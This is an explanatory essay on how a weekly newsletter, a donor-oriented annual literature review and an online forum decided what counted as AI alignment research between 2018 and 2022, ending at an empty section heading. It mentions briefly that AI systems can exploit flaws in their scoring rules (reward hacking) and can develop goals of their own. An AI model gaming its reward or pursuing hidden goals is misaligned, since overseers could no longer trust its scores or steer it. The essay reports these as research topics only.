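# How a newsletter, annual reviews and a forum shaped what counted as AI alignment research

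## Alignment research in 2018, a small field without a journal

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In 2018 perhaps one or two hundred people did it, many of them at a handful of institutes and companies in Berkeley, San Francisco, Oxford and London. They had no journal, but three informal outlets did some of what journals do in other fields. The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email that Rohin Shah began in April 2018. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, published a yearly literature review and charity comparison from 2016 to 2021. The AI Alignment Forum, a website, opened in October 2018. All three listed research, sorted it and praised some of it. It is harder to say how far their choices determined what other people counted as alignment research, because those choices could also have reflected an existing consensus.

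### What the word covered

AI safety is the wider label, covering alignment as well as robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions), misuse, governance and other sources of harm. A language model that writes fraudulent emails at a criminal's request is a safety problem, even though it does exactly what its user intends. Researchers mixed the categories freely. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from that period, included both reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its scoring rule, and distributional shift, where test conditions differ from training conditions. Most people would call the first an alignment problem and the second a robustness problem.

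Researchers also disagreed about what alignment meant. In April, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, offered a deliberately narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018). He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", so only the system's motive matters. In his example, the system buys apples because it believes that H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is mistaken about H's preference. Better information would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means for a person.

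He also explained how he came to use the word "alignment". He had previously used the term "control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That term covers every way of coping with a machine whose preferences differ from its operator's, including confining it to a secure computer. Alignment means trying to avoid that difference.

Other definitions from the period are broader. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which required an agent both to understand those intentions and to achieve them robustly. The apple-buyer does not meet that definition. Christiano also used a looser definition in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note for a funding call, where he took the phrase to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".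 Carroll surveyed the literature in December 2018 in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found no single accepted definition, though he thought Christiano's had gained some traction.

The choice of definition affected which problems looked important. Shah recast Christiano's definition as splitting the whole problem into two steps, first building a system that is trying to do what we want and then making it competent enough to succeed. One reader liked the explanation but disliked the split, because it moved problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, into the "competence" half, where they would seem less pressing. Christiano replied that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrow definition anyway, which, if he was right, meant the disagreement was more about emphasis than about whose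 work counted as alignment.

### The main groups and their approaches

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was the oldest group that worked almost entirely on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it, and Nate Soares led it in 2018. It specialised in mathematics that university departments were unlikely to produce. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, was Bostrom's group at Oxford, and its staff wrote on strategy and policy as well as technical questions. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had set up at Berkeley in 2016, did more conventional machine-learning research. OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, were companies trying to build powerful AI, and each had a safety team. Larks reported modest planned budgets for 2019, about $4.8 million for MIRI and about $3 million for CHAI.

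These groups disagreed about where to begin. MIRI specialised in agent foundations, which starts from the view that nobody has an adequate theory of what a reasoning agent is. Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside the world it reasons about, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real machine is a small part of its world and has to reason about itself and copies of itself. MIRI's researchers looked for places where existing theory fails under those conditions and tried to fix them. Their best-known result of the period, logical induction (2016), is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on such statements, and requires that no trader can exploit those prices without limit. Many other desirable properties follow from that one requirement.

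Value learning starts instead from the idea that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a machine should infer it from what they do and say. CHAI did much of this work. One common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann at FHI showed that if a person may be irrational in unknown ways, almost any set of goals is compatible with the same behaviour, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A machine therefore needs assumptions about human error that it cannot learn from behaviour alone.

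Iterated amplification was Christiano's proposal, and it addresses the point at which tasks become too hard for a person to judge directly. The steps go roughly like this:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier sub-questions.
2. The current AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers into an overall judgement.
3. The developers train the system to reproduce that judgement by itself, which makes it somewhat more capable.
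4. The person repeats the exercise with the improved system as assistant.

The hope is that each round adds ability and keeps the person's intentions intact. But Yudkowsky argued that most ways of combining many small answers would lose some alignment, and that the loss would compound with every round. He also argued that finding a method without this defect would be about as hard as the original problem.

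Prosaic alignment is Christiano's name for a bet about what kind of AI is coming. He thought it conceivable that people would build human-level AI with roughly the machine-learning methods they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Since nobody would know how to align such a system, he considered it a natural case to study first. Iterated amplification is one approach based on that bet. Many people in agent foundations thought the field lacked the concepts to make the bet safely, and much of the later argument over what deserved attention was between these two positions.

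### How many people

No one took a census of alignment researchers in 2018. When the Forum launched, its developers wrote of "the 50-100 people working in the field", and in the same text they put the Forum's membership at about 50 to 100. Either nearly everyone in the field had already joined, or the developers were treating their own members as the whole field. Either way, the two figures are not independent, and the membership figure depended on whom the developers and their advisers had invited.

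Shah made another estimate of the field's size in April 2019, when he tried to work out who was reading his newsletter. He reckoned that even if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of his 889 subscribers. His estimate is larger than the earlier one partly because it includes the strategy and policy researchers. Both estimates come from insiders with a particular kind of work in mind, and a count that included every academic who studied robustness would presumably have been much higher. By either estimate, the field was small enough that a weekly email could plausibly reach nearly everyone in it.

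### Where the results went

Computer scientists tend to publish at conferences and post free preprints on arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. Alignment researchers with conventional papers did the same. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) collected references on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the range of human abilities), which they called an "emerging field". They posted the preprint in May, then published a nine-page version in the proceedings of IJCAI, a general AI conference.

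Much alignment writing, unlike a conference paper, consisted of informal arguments about machines that did not exist yet, with no experiment and often no theorem. Authors posted it on whatever sites they used. OpenAI and DeepMind's safety researchers had blogs, as did Christiano, whose blog was AI-Alignment.com. MIRI ran the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for its mathematicians, and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, accepted almost anything. Someone who wanted to follow iterated amplification in 2018 had to read Christiano's blog for the idea, a preprint for the first implementation, and his long online exchange with Yudkowsky for the objections.

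In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new findings internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, so from then on nobody compiling alignment research could cover the whole field.

The people who built the Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. An online forum seemed to them to offer faster and more thorough peer review, though this was a hope rather than a finding. Their comparison shows that the lack of a journal was partly a choice, and that they expected a website to help set the field's standards.

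Even people working in the field found it hard to keep up. In *Ai Newsletters* (2018), published the day the Forum launched, Rosie Campbell of CHAI complained mildly about the pace of AI news and recommended her colleague Shah's newsletter, which had a highlights section for readers short of time.

### Three outlets

The Alignment Newsletter began as weekly emails that Shah, a PhD student at CHAI, wrote for his colleagues about new work relevant to alignment. On 9 April 2018, two days after Christiano published his definition, he sent the first issue of a public version to himself and one test recipient. Each issue summarised work that Shah thought researchers should know about and gave his opinions on it. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that it had eight active summarisers by September 2019, all with the option of pay. By May 2022 it had over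 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time.) The last episode listed for its audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is number 173, from July 2022.

Larks wrote for donors, and each December from 2016 to 2021 read through the year's papers by organisation and compared each organisation's output with its budget, as a securities analyst might assess companies. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Their title changed with the field's vocabulary. The first referred to "AI Risk", the next was the *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, and in 2018 "AI Safety" became "AI Alignment", although the core organisations under review stayed much the same.

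The team behind LessWrong built the AI Alignment Forum. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, explained that it was replacing MIRI's older site because agent foundations was "one particular paradigm" and researchers in other paradigms needed to be able to talk to each other. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the older site to around 2015, the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. Only members could post directly, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Habryka, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, promised newcomers three introductory series of posts, on embedded agency (MIRI's work on agents inside their world), value learning and iterated amplification. A beginner who arrived that autumn therefore found the field already divided into those three parts.

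### Listing, labelling and ranking

Sociologists call part of what such outlets do boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for how scientists attribute chosen characteristics to science to set it apart from other intellectual activities. His main cases are public arguments, such as the lectures in which the Victorian physicist John Tyndall distinguished science from religion and from mechanics. But Gieryn also pointed out that people draw such lines every day without any theory of science. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific, decisions that affect money and careers.

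The three alignment outlets look more like the administrators and editors than like Tyndall, since they addressed mainly researchers, donors and would-be researchers. They had less power than a journal editor. An author they all ignored could still post a paper on arXiv and call it alignment research, but would get less attention and possibly less funding.

An outlet can set a field's boundary by listing work (including it at all), labelling it (putting it in a category) and ranking it (deciding whether to single it out as important). Suppose that in 2018 two graduate students train a simulated warehouse robot on human ratings, then dim the lights and measure how often it still does what the raters wanted. Shah lists their paper in the newsletter with a link and a short summary. He labels it as robustness instead of learning from human feedback, so readers who care about the second category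 skip it. He also leaves it out of the highlights, the items at the top of an issue that he most wants researchers to know about. Anyone who later counts the entries in the newsletter's archive will count the paper as part of the field, but a busy researcher who reads only the highlights will not see it there.

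## How the Alignment Newsletter chose papers

In 2018 Shun Zhang and colleagues wrote a paper about how a machine can do its job without disturbing things that people want left alone. They describe the machine's surroundings as a list of features, each locked (the machine must not change it), free or unknown. If an operator labelled every feature, standard methods could find the best safe plan, but the labelling would be very tedious. So the machine asks about the unknown features (a cleaning robot might ask whether it may move the rug), and the paper gives algorithms that keep the number of questions down.

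Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, listed this paper under "Preventing bad behavior" and explained it in a paragraph, but did not make it a highlight. In the opinion that followed, he called it a good first step. He also pointed out that a person still had to choose which features the machine should consider, and that a realistic task might need far too many questions, a problem that could not show up in the paper's toy environments.

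### A reading list for CHAI

The newsletter started when someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own use, so he offered to do it for everyone. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he explains that he saved colleagues time by adding a quick summary of each paper and telling them in which circumstances they should read it.

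He ran this internal version for a little under two months before opening it to the public. By the fourth internal issue he had found more links than he could summarise, so he began sending some without comment. He also put more work into sorting items into categories. He was cautious about the public launch because he thought people were willing to try only so many new things, and that a newsletter that soon stopped would waste that willingness. He privately committed to at least six months, provided other people still found it valuable.

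A list made for one research group will probably lean towards that group's work, and Shah's later account fits this. He recalled that at first only a few subfields had seemed particularly relevant to him, above all reward learning, which is part of the value-learning work that CHAI specialised in.

### Finding, judging and filing

Shah found material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and on Arxiv Sanity, a website that helps readers filter new arXiv preprints. Arxiv Sanity was his main source of academic papers, so it is the most likely place for him to have found the paper by Zhang and colleagues. By April 2019 it had more or less stopped working for him, and he did not know why. Twitter had also got worse, because it kept showing him attention-grabbing posts that had little to do with research. He asked readers for a better way to find material. Recommendation systems that he did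 not control or understand were therefore doing part of the selection before he saw anything.

Shah thought he could decide in about five minutes whether to include something, and that he was usually right. Reading it properly and writing it up took much longer. Each item went into a spreadsheet. He told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and "incidentally also sends out a changelog" every week. The public version of the spreadsheet contained everything he had sent out and a few other papers. A script turned the new rows into the email and checked them for mistakes, such as an opinion with no summary.

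At launch, the summaries were meant only to help researchers decide whether to read a paper. Within months, Shah wanted some of the summaries to replace the paper for anyone who did not need the details. He considered the opinions "probably the key feature", because authors naturally think their own work is important, and a researcher who had not done the work could better judge how important it was. His own work lacked this outside opinion, and he said he saw no easy way to provide one.

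In the spring of 2021, Shah explained more precisely that the summary contained what the authors would agree with and the opinion contained what he believed himself. However, he usually left claims he thought were wrong out of the summary unless they were central to the article. He often let authors comment before publication, and he reported that they were usually happy apart from specific quibbles. Even so, someone who read only the summary got a slightly corrected version of the paper and could not see where Shah had corrected it.

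### What the headings meant

Issue 13 is useful to examine because many people outside the mailing list probably saw it. Habryka featured it on LessWrong, partly because he thought it was a good starting point for new readers.

The "Technical AI alignment" section opened with "Technical agendas and prioritization", which contained four arguments about what researchers should work on. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, for example, explained why the field needed mathematicians as well as scientists, and Jon Gauthier warned that a change in how people build AI could make much current safety work useless. Shah summarized each argument and gave his opinion of it. A piece didn't need results to appear here, but it did need a view about the direction of the field that Shah thought worth answering.

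"Iterated distillation and amplification", another name for Christiano's proposal, had its own heading, and the only entry under it was a long set of questions and answers about his research agenda. A separate heading makes a proposal look like an established branch of research, and a newcomer could not have told from the email that this one had developed around one researcher's idea. The "Agent foundations" heading had two links under it and no commentary.

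Perhaps the most consequential label was "Learning human intent". Under it, Shah listed a blog post by Abram Demski, which argued that even a perfect description of human preferences would not make a machine aligned, followed by three machine-learning papers about inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. None of the papers has "alignment" or "safety" in its title, and their authors may not have thought of themselves as working on either. By putting the papers under this heading, Shah told readers that they were alignment research.

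Papers on interpretability (explaining how a trained system reaches its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a system fail) came lower down, followed by general machine learning. In later issues the general work appeared under "Other progress in AI", a heading for work that Shah did not consider alignment but included because he thought alignment researchers needed a good idea of how AI was developing.

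An item could be highlighted without being labelled as alignment research. The first highlight of issue 13 was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateurs at the video game Dota 2. Shah was particularly surprised that they had learned long-term planning without any fundamentally new method. The choice fits his later description of a highlight as something most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. He said that a paper full of practical tips for training systems on human feedback might be excellent and have a large effect, but he would probably not highlight it because many researchers did not work with such systems. This test favours surprising results and broad arguments over careful improvements to one technique.

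The newsletter's headings changed to suit what people were publishing. The autumn 2018 issue *alignment newsletter 31* has a heading called "Embedded agency sequence", after a series of posts that the AI Alignment Forum had just launched with. The Forum editors' decision about how to present the field had become a category in the newsletter, at least for that issue. Early issue titles gave only a number and sometimes a date, but LessWrong's index of the newsletter shows that from issue 54, in the spring of 2019, Shah normally singled out one topic in the title, where even people who never opened the issue would see it.

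### The rule against harsh criticism

Before the launch, Shah decided not to publish strong criticism of particular pieces of research. He gave three reasons in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. First, his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding, and he thought there was about a 90% chance that a bad impression of a paper would improve once he had talked to its authors. Second, he worried that a newsletter read by so much of a small field could cause an information cascade, in which people copy a belief from one another and mistake the agreement for evidence. Third, he did not want to alienate anyone.

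Shah still wrote the criticisms down. The script produced two versions of each issue, a private one for CHAI that included any strong critiques and a public one without them. If he summarised another group's paper without adding an opinion, outside readers could not tell whether he had nothing to add or had shared a criticism only with CHAI.

The public version still included some disagreement despite the rule. In issue 13, Shah wrote that he disagreed with Demski's post but had most likely misunderstood it. He also objected to an agenda by Vadim Kosoy, who wanted to build a general mathematical theory of intelligence and state alignment problems within it. Shah thought this level of rigour would take much longer than the time available. Readers could use these objections, but the public version did not plainly say that any piece of work was bad.

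Shah accepted that under this policy he was more likely to give a false impression by accident, because he was not saying everything he believed. He was less troubled by the loss of open argument, because he could argue on the Forum, by email or in person. One reader thought the policy sensible for a newsletter but said it gave him less reason to write in with corrections.

The rule was fairly well justified as a way to protect individual authors. A hasty, damning paragraph sent to most of a small field could seriously harm a young researcher, and Shah expected such paragraphs to be wrong most of the time. But the rule also made the newsletter a poor guide to quality, since its public archive contains favourable verdicts and mild reservations but no condemnations. Anyone who relied on that archive to learn what Shah thought of the field would think his view more favourable than it was.

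### Who did the work

In the newsletter's first year, Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue. In September 2018 Richard Ngo offered to write summaries on a range of subjects, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. By April 2019 the three spent a total of 15 to 20 hours on each issue, of which Ngo and Hendrycks contributed two to five. Shah estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in a year. He would have spent about half of that time reading papers anyway, but the other half equaled the time he spent on two of his research projects combined.

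The volume of writing kept growing, especially after the Forum opened. Shah considered paying people to summarise, accepting contributions from anyone, and writing a guide to train new contributors. In April 2019 he decided against all three, because it seemed better to summarise a smaller share of the work and link to the rest.

Shah changed his mind within months. The newsletter dropped to one issue every two weeks that summer, and in August he published a call for contributors. In September, CHAI announced a paid team with a formal application process and standard procedures. Georg Arndt took over publishing from Shah.

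The arrangement worked for a while. Weekly issues resumed, Shah spent less time on them, and he found the new people easier to train than he had expected. But by the spring of 2021, more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute had stopped writing summaries, the others wrote only occasionally, and Shah was again producing most of the content. He did not regard this as a failure, since most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped. Keeping the scheme going would have required recruiting periodically, and he chose not to because by then he wanted a different kind of newsletter.

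### From a database to a selection

In 2019, Shah hoped the spreadsheet would become "a somewhat comprehensive database of the AI safety literature". He knew it was not one yet, because it had little from before 2018 and he often left out good work in agent foundations that he found hard to understand. He expected to keep adding links even where he could not keep up with summaries. When a reader suggested that OpenAI or DeepMind might already maintain such a database internally, he replied that he was 95% confident nobody did. He also recommended the yearly literature review as a supplement, so that readers would see someone else's view of what mattered.

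Two years later he said that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and that he was now choosing articles partly by how much they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. Other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, particularly among academic papers. He added that the newsletter had become a less good overview of the field, though he still thought it pretty good.

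He attributed the change to his own development. When he started the newsletter, he was new to the field and everything in it confused him. His views seemed to change completely every couple of months, so he had no firm basis for leaving things out. His views settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. From then on he was filling in details within a framework, and he thought he could tell which papers mattered to it.

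A few weeks later, in issue 149, Shah set out a slightly more generous inclusion criterion. An article had to contain some idea that was new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He still tried to cover almost every new, high-quality piece directly about alignment. For the much larger body of work that was only relevant to alignment, he relied on quick intuitive judgements, and many good articles never got a summary.

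On this description, the narrowing mainly affected neighbouring fields. A robustness paper from a university group was less likely to be included than in 2018, but a Forum post about aligning powerful AI would probably still get in if Shah thought it was good. His framework could still affect how he treated work directly about alignment, because he also judged whether the evidence for an idea was decent. An unfamiliar theoretical approach was presumably less likely to pass that test than a refinement of something he already believed.

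### Two issues compared

The item counts below for issues 13 and 149 give some idea of the difference. An item that appears both in the highlights and under its own heading counts once. The counts leave out the statement of editorial policy, which was the only highlight of issue 149. Where the two issues used different headings, items are grouped by subject.

| | Issue 13 (July 2018) | Issue 149 (spring 2021) |
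|---|---|---|
| **All items** | 25 | 6 |
| Summary and opinion | 7 | 2 |
| Summary only | 1 | 4 |
| Recommendation without a summary | 1 | 0 |
| Link only | 16 | 0 |
| **By subject** | | |
| Alignment | 12 | 4 |
| Interpretability, adversarial examples, interaction between agents | 4 | 0 |
| General machine learning | 8 | 1 |
| News | 1 | 1 |

The total fell by three quarters, almost entirely because Shah stopped including bare links. He said he dropped them because nobody seemed to click on them, a reason unrelated to his views on alignment. The number of items he summarised fell only from eight to six, and the later summaries are generally longer.

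Issues 13 and 149 differ more in whose work Shah included. The 12 alignment items in issue 13 came from MIRI's circle, people writing about Christiano's agenda and several academic groups. Of the four in issue 149, two were posts by Christiano and one was a paper Shah co-wrote. He disclosed his authorship and gave no opinion on the paper. In the fourth, Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues explained that a robot that has learned to pass a person on the right may be unable to learn to pass on the left through small adjustments, because a route halfway between the two would run into the person.

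That pattern fits Shah's admission that he chose papers based on whether he agreed with them, but two issues are too few to establish it. Christiano may have published a lot that week. The evidence that Shah's use of links changed is stronger, because he described the change himself. It made the newsletter less useful for mapping the field, since in 2018 a paper that Shah had no time for, or did not understand, could still appear as a title under a heading.

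In 2021 Shah asked readers, even those who deferred to him completely, not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that he often misjudged a paper's importance by the standards of his own framework. He also chose items based on how useful they would be for other researchers to know about, which can differ greatly from how useful the work is to the world. For example, an advance on a known problem might matter a lot but give people outside that subfield little reason to read about it.

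The warning is sound, but Shah also gave advice that made it harder to heed. He told busy readers to look only at the highlights, which he selected more strictly than anything else. Those readers would see one or two items a week, recommended by Shah, with nothing to compare them with, and could easily conclude that these were the best papers of the week.

### How it ended

The newsletter began to fall behind its weekly schedule in its fourth year. Between issue 145, which marked the third anniversary in April 2021, and issue 171 in January 2022, Shah published roughly one issue every 11 days. He then published nothing for more than five months.

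In issue 172, published in early July 2022, Shah apologised for the gap. He wrote that he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but could not realistically promise a weekly issue. Issue 172 contained no research summaries, only notices of jobs, prizes and a survey. Issue 173, published later that month, returned to the usual format of summaries and opinions. Its highlights were two papers on large language models from DeepMind, where Shah had been working since at least spring 2021.

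No issue seems to have appeared after number 173. It was still the last one listed in LessWrong's index in November 2025, in the episode list of Shah's podcast in April 2026, and in another directory's copy of that list in June. Shah had told readers in 2019 that if he ever decided to stop, he would continue for three more months for stability, but he announced no such decision in issue 172. He had been writing most of the newsletter himself since 2021 at the latest, so a few busy months were enough to interrupt it, and something similar may explain the lack of later issues.

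## How the annual reviews chose and judged research

Shah chose papers for researchers deciding what to read, while Larks wrote for donors deciding where to give. Larks therefore judged organisations, and treated papers mainly as evidence about the organisations behind them. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, he compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a donation saves, but nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Larks had warned in his first edition, in 2016, that he would have to rely on a lot of judgement instead.

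### Organisations and their papers

In 2016 Larks considered finding good researchers and paying them directly. If he admired logical induction, he could fund Scott Garrabrant, its lead author, and ignore MIRI. He preferred to judge organisations because it kept them accountable. He also thought that if individual skill were all that mattered, it would make little difference which institution received the money and hired the researchers.

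Larks judged each organisation by what it had published in the past year. Because the reviews came out in December, that year ran from December to November (1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021 in the 2021 edition). Relying on publications put new organisations at a disadvantage, which Larks thought was right, at least for donors without inside knowledge. He compared new organisations to startups, which raise money first from people who know them well and only later, once they have a record, from the general public.

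He mostly left out outreach, partly because interest in AI safety had clearly grown but he could not tell who deserved the credit. He also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical papers did this better than popular or political campaigns.

When a paper had authors at several institutions, as most did, he gave most of the credit to the first author's employer, since in this field the first author has usually done most of the work. MIRI, for example, received only part of the credit for a 2016 paper on how agents can reason about one another, because the lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. If someone belonged both to a university and to a group working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), the group got the credit.

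The focus on papers could change the verdict on a whole organisation. In 2017 MIRI told Larks that some of its main achievements that year were posts on its own forum for mathematicians. He found the posts interesting but considered them unfinished work and gave no credit for them until someone wrote them up as papers. He acknowledged that counting only papers made it look like a poor year for MIRI, although someone who also counted the posts might conclude that it was speeding up.

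### What earned less credit

Larks had a simple model of how the field would succeed. Researchers find interesting problems and solve them, and both steps attract more researchers, who find more problems. Most of his criteria follow from this model and from his views about politics and markets. One reader of a later edition thought the model was badly wrong, arguing that a growing field produces more noise, which makes deep work harder for most people. That reader wanted the field to aim for depth and accept growth only as a by-product.

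Larks gave policy papers little weight. He thought governments made policy on technical subjects by listening to experts, so nothing useful would happen until leading machine-learning researchers agreed there was a problem. He also thought that campaigning for regulation before then could turn those researchers against safety work, which they might come to see as they saw opposition to genetically modified food. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. He called this an impression and offered little evidence beyond the history of nuclear power, where scientists accepted strict rules and many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists.

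The discount affected his judgements of particular works. He thought *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by a large group of authors on how criminals and governments might exploit AI, was a good introduction for policymakers. But he marked it down because he doubted that politicians could help much and because it hardly touched on existential risk. He told readers who worried more about misuse that it was a good paper for them, so donors with different priorities could adjust for his.

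He also gave little weight to strategy papers, which address broad questions such as how competition to build AI might unfold. In 2018 he explained that fewer of them were changing his mind, and in 2019 he added that people in the field would probably write them whether or not donors paid. He made an exception for arguments about which technical approach was more promising.

Larks considered technical papers far more valuable than wordy ones, but in 2019 he admitted that, as a non-expert, he found the wordy ones much easier to understand and evaluate. He also said he had not generally checked the proofs in the technical papers.

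Three popular subjects earned credit only if the work had some direct bearing on AGI:

- **Self-driving cars.** Accidents would be local, and manufacturers had strong reasons to prevent them, so Larks expected private companies to solve the problem.
- **Unemployment.** New technology had always created new jobs. A machine able to replace people in nearly every job would be close to AGI, and by then survival would be a bigger worry than work.
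- **Algorithmic bias.** Larks thought most of the discussion came from people who disliked what systems had learned from the data and wanted them to reflect the writer's own moral views.

The argument about bias is the weakest. A system that learns from data recording past discrimination may repeat that discrimination, which is a case of a machine doing something its users did not intend. Larks partly conceded this in 2019, when he wrote that bias had at least some connection to value learning.

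Another test was whether somebody would have produced a result anyway. Car companies, for example, will do some safety research to sell cars, so a donor who pays for the same research adds little. In 2017 Larks also suggested that work that improved safety only "locally", without addressing the larger problems, probably hastened the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. He said there were many papers like this but declined to name them.

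MIRI's agent foundations work did very well on this test, since hardly anyone else would have done it. But in 2016 Larks thought that advanced AI might be developed in a way that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for instance just by making neural networks bigger. In 2018 he set out the case for improving the safety of current systems and the case for reasoning directly about superintelligent ones, and said he did not know how to weigh the two. His criteria therefore did not settle the argument between prosaic alignment and agent foundations.

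### What an entry looked like

Entries ranged from one sentence to a long paragraph. Larks usually explained the idea, said what he liked about it and raised an objection. If a paper particularly impressed him, he added that he thought it was "an excellent paper" overall.

In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks discussed DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments. Shared tests had helped machine learning to progress, and he hoped that one day a paper without a section on the Gridworlds would look odd. Of the papers that cited the Gridworlds in the year after their release, he found only one that had used the environments, although a blog post by Alex Turner had used them too. He also warned that developers could fake a pass by giving a system information it was not supposed to have.

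In 2019 he gave the same verdict to *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, even though he had trouble understanding it. Turner's group wanted to stop a machine from doing irreversible damage while it pursued its main goal. They reasoned that such damage would probably be bad for at least one goal in a randomly generated set, so they made the machine take account of those goals too. Larks was surprised that this worked when the set did not include the goal people really had. He also could not see how the method avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann had found in inferring human goals. He accepted that it apparently did, so his verdict must have rested partly on the reported results.

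Larks's entry on Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) shows how he gave policy work less weight. Cihon, at FHI, argued that international technical standards should include safety requirements. Larks gave no overall verdict, but replied in a couple of sentences that standards normally make existing good practice compulsory, and that nobody had yet developed good practice for the long-term problem.

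Larks discussed roughly 90 works in each of these two reviews and called seven of them excellent papers in 2018 and nine in 2019. The label served much the same purpose as a highlight in Shah's newsletter. Most of the papers that received it were technical, but his discounts did not rule out non-technical work. One of the seven from 2018 was the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about whom self-driving cars should save in an accident. Larks thought self-driving cars mattered little as a safety problem, but he admired the researchers for asking people what they thought instead of substituting the values of programmers or politicians.

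In 2019 he began tagging each paper by topic so that readers could search for a subject across organisations. He described the 19 tags as "un-scientifically-chosen", and they included Agent Foundations, Amplification, Decision_Theory, Politics and Shortterm. Nearly every paper got just one tag, and some of his choices were debatable. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is about how a trained system might develop goals of its own. Larks listed it in MIRI's section and tagged it Agent Foundations, so a reader who searched for ML_safety would have missed it. By 2021 the list no longer had ML_safety but included Interpretability, Robustness and ValueLearning.

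### Authors outside the listed organisations

Larks put work from outside the reviewed organisations in a section called "Other Research" near the end. In 2018 he warned that he had missed a lot there because he had concentrated on papers that could help someone decide where to donate. He gave the example of Kosoy's research agenda, which he called a worthy contribution but did not review. Shah had summarised the agenda and disagreed with it that summer.

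The same edition has an entry for Adrian Currie's paper on the difficulties of experimenting with geoengineering, deliberate large-scale interference with the climate, because Currie worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In 2019 CSER's section included papers on animal feed and on debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Larks said the focus was AI and later complained that CSER's topics were too scattered. But once he had decided to review an organisation, he tended to include whatever it had published. As a result, a paper about soybeans could get an entry while a full agenda for aligning AI got only a mention.

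Michael Cohen's papers moved between sections for similar reasons. In 2018 Larks gave the Australian National University its own section and put Cohen's design for a safe question-answering machine there. In 2019 he gave the university no section and listed a later version of the design under "Other Research" with much the same description, so a donor reading only about organisations would have missed it. By 2021 Cohen had a paper in FHI's section, near the top of the review.

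Outsiders could still do well if Larks read their work. In 2016 he thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was arguably the paper of the year, though none of the safety organisations he reviewed had produced it. The paper listed research problems that mainstream engineers could start on immediately. Three of the nine papers he called excellent in 2019 came from the "Other Research" category. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt's overview of alignment research, existed only as a Google document.

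Larks's reviews were less complete for large university groups. CHAI and its associated academics produced so much that he could cover only a sample, and in 2021 he said he understated their output far more than anyone else's. Because he aimed to compare output with budgets, this probably made CHAI look less productive than it was, unless readers remembered the warning.

Organisations also had some control over what appeared. Larks showed many of them drafts of their sections before publication. FHI asked to be left out of the comparison in the *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, so he briefly described two pieces of its research and gave no opinion on whether to fund it. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, asked him after publication to remove its section. He reluctantly did so and left a note in its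 place.

### When MIRI stopped publishing

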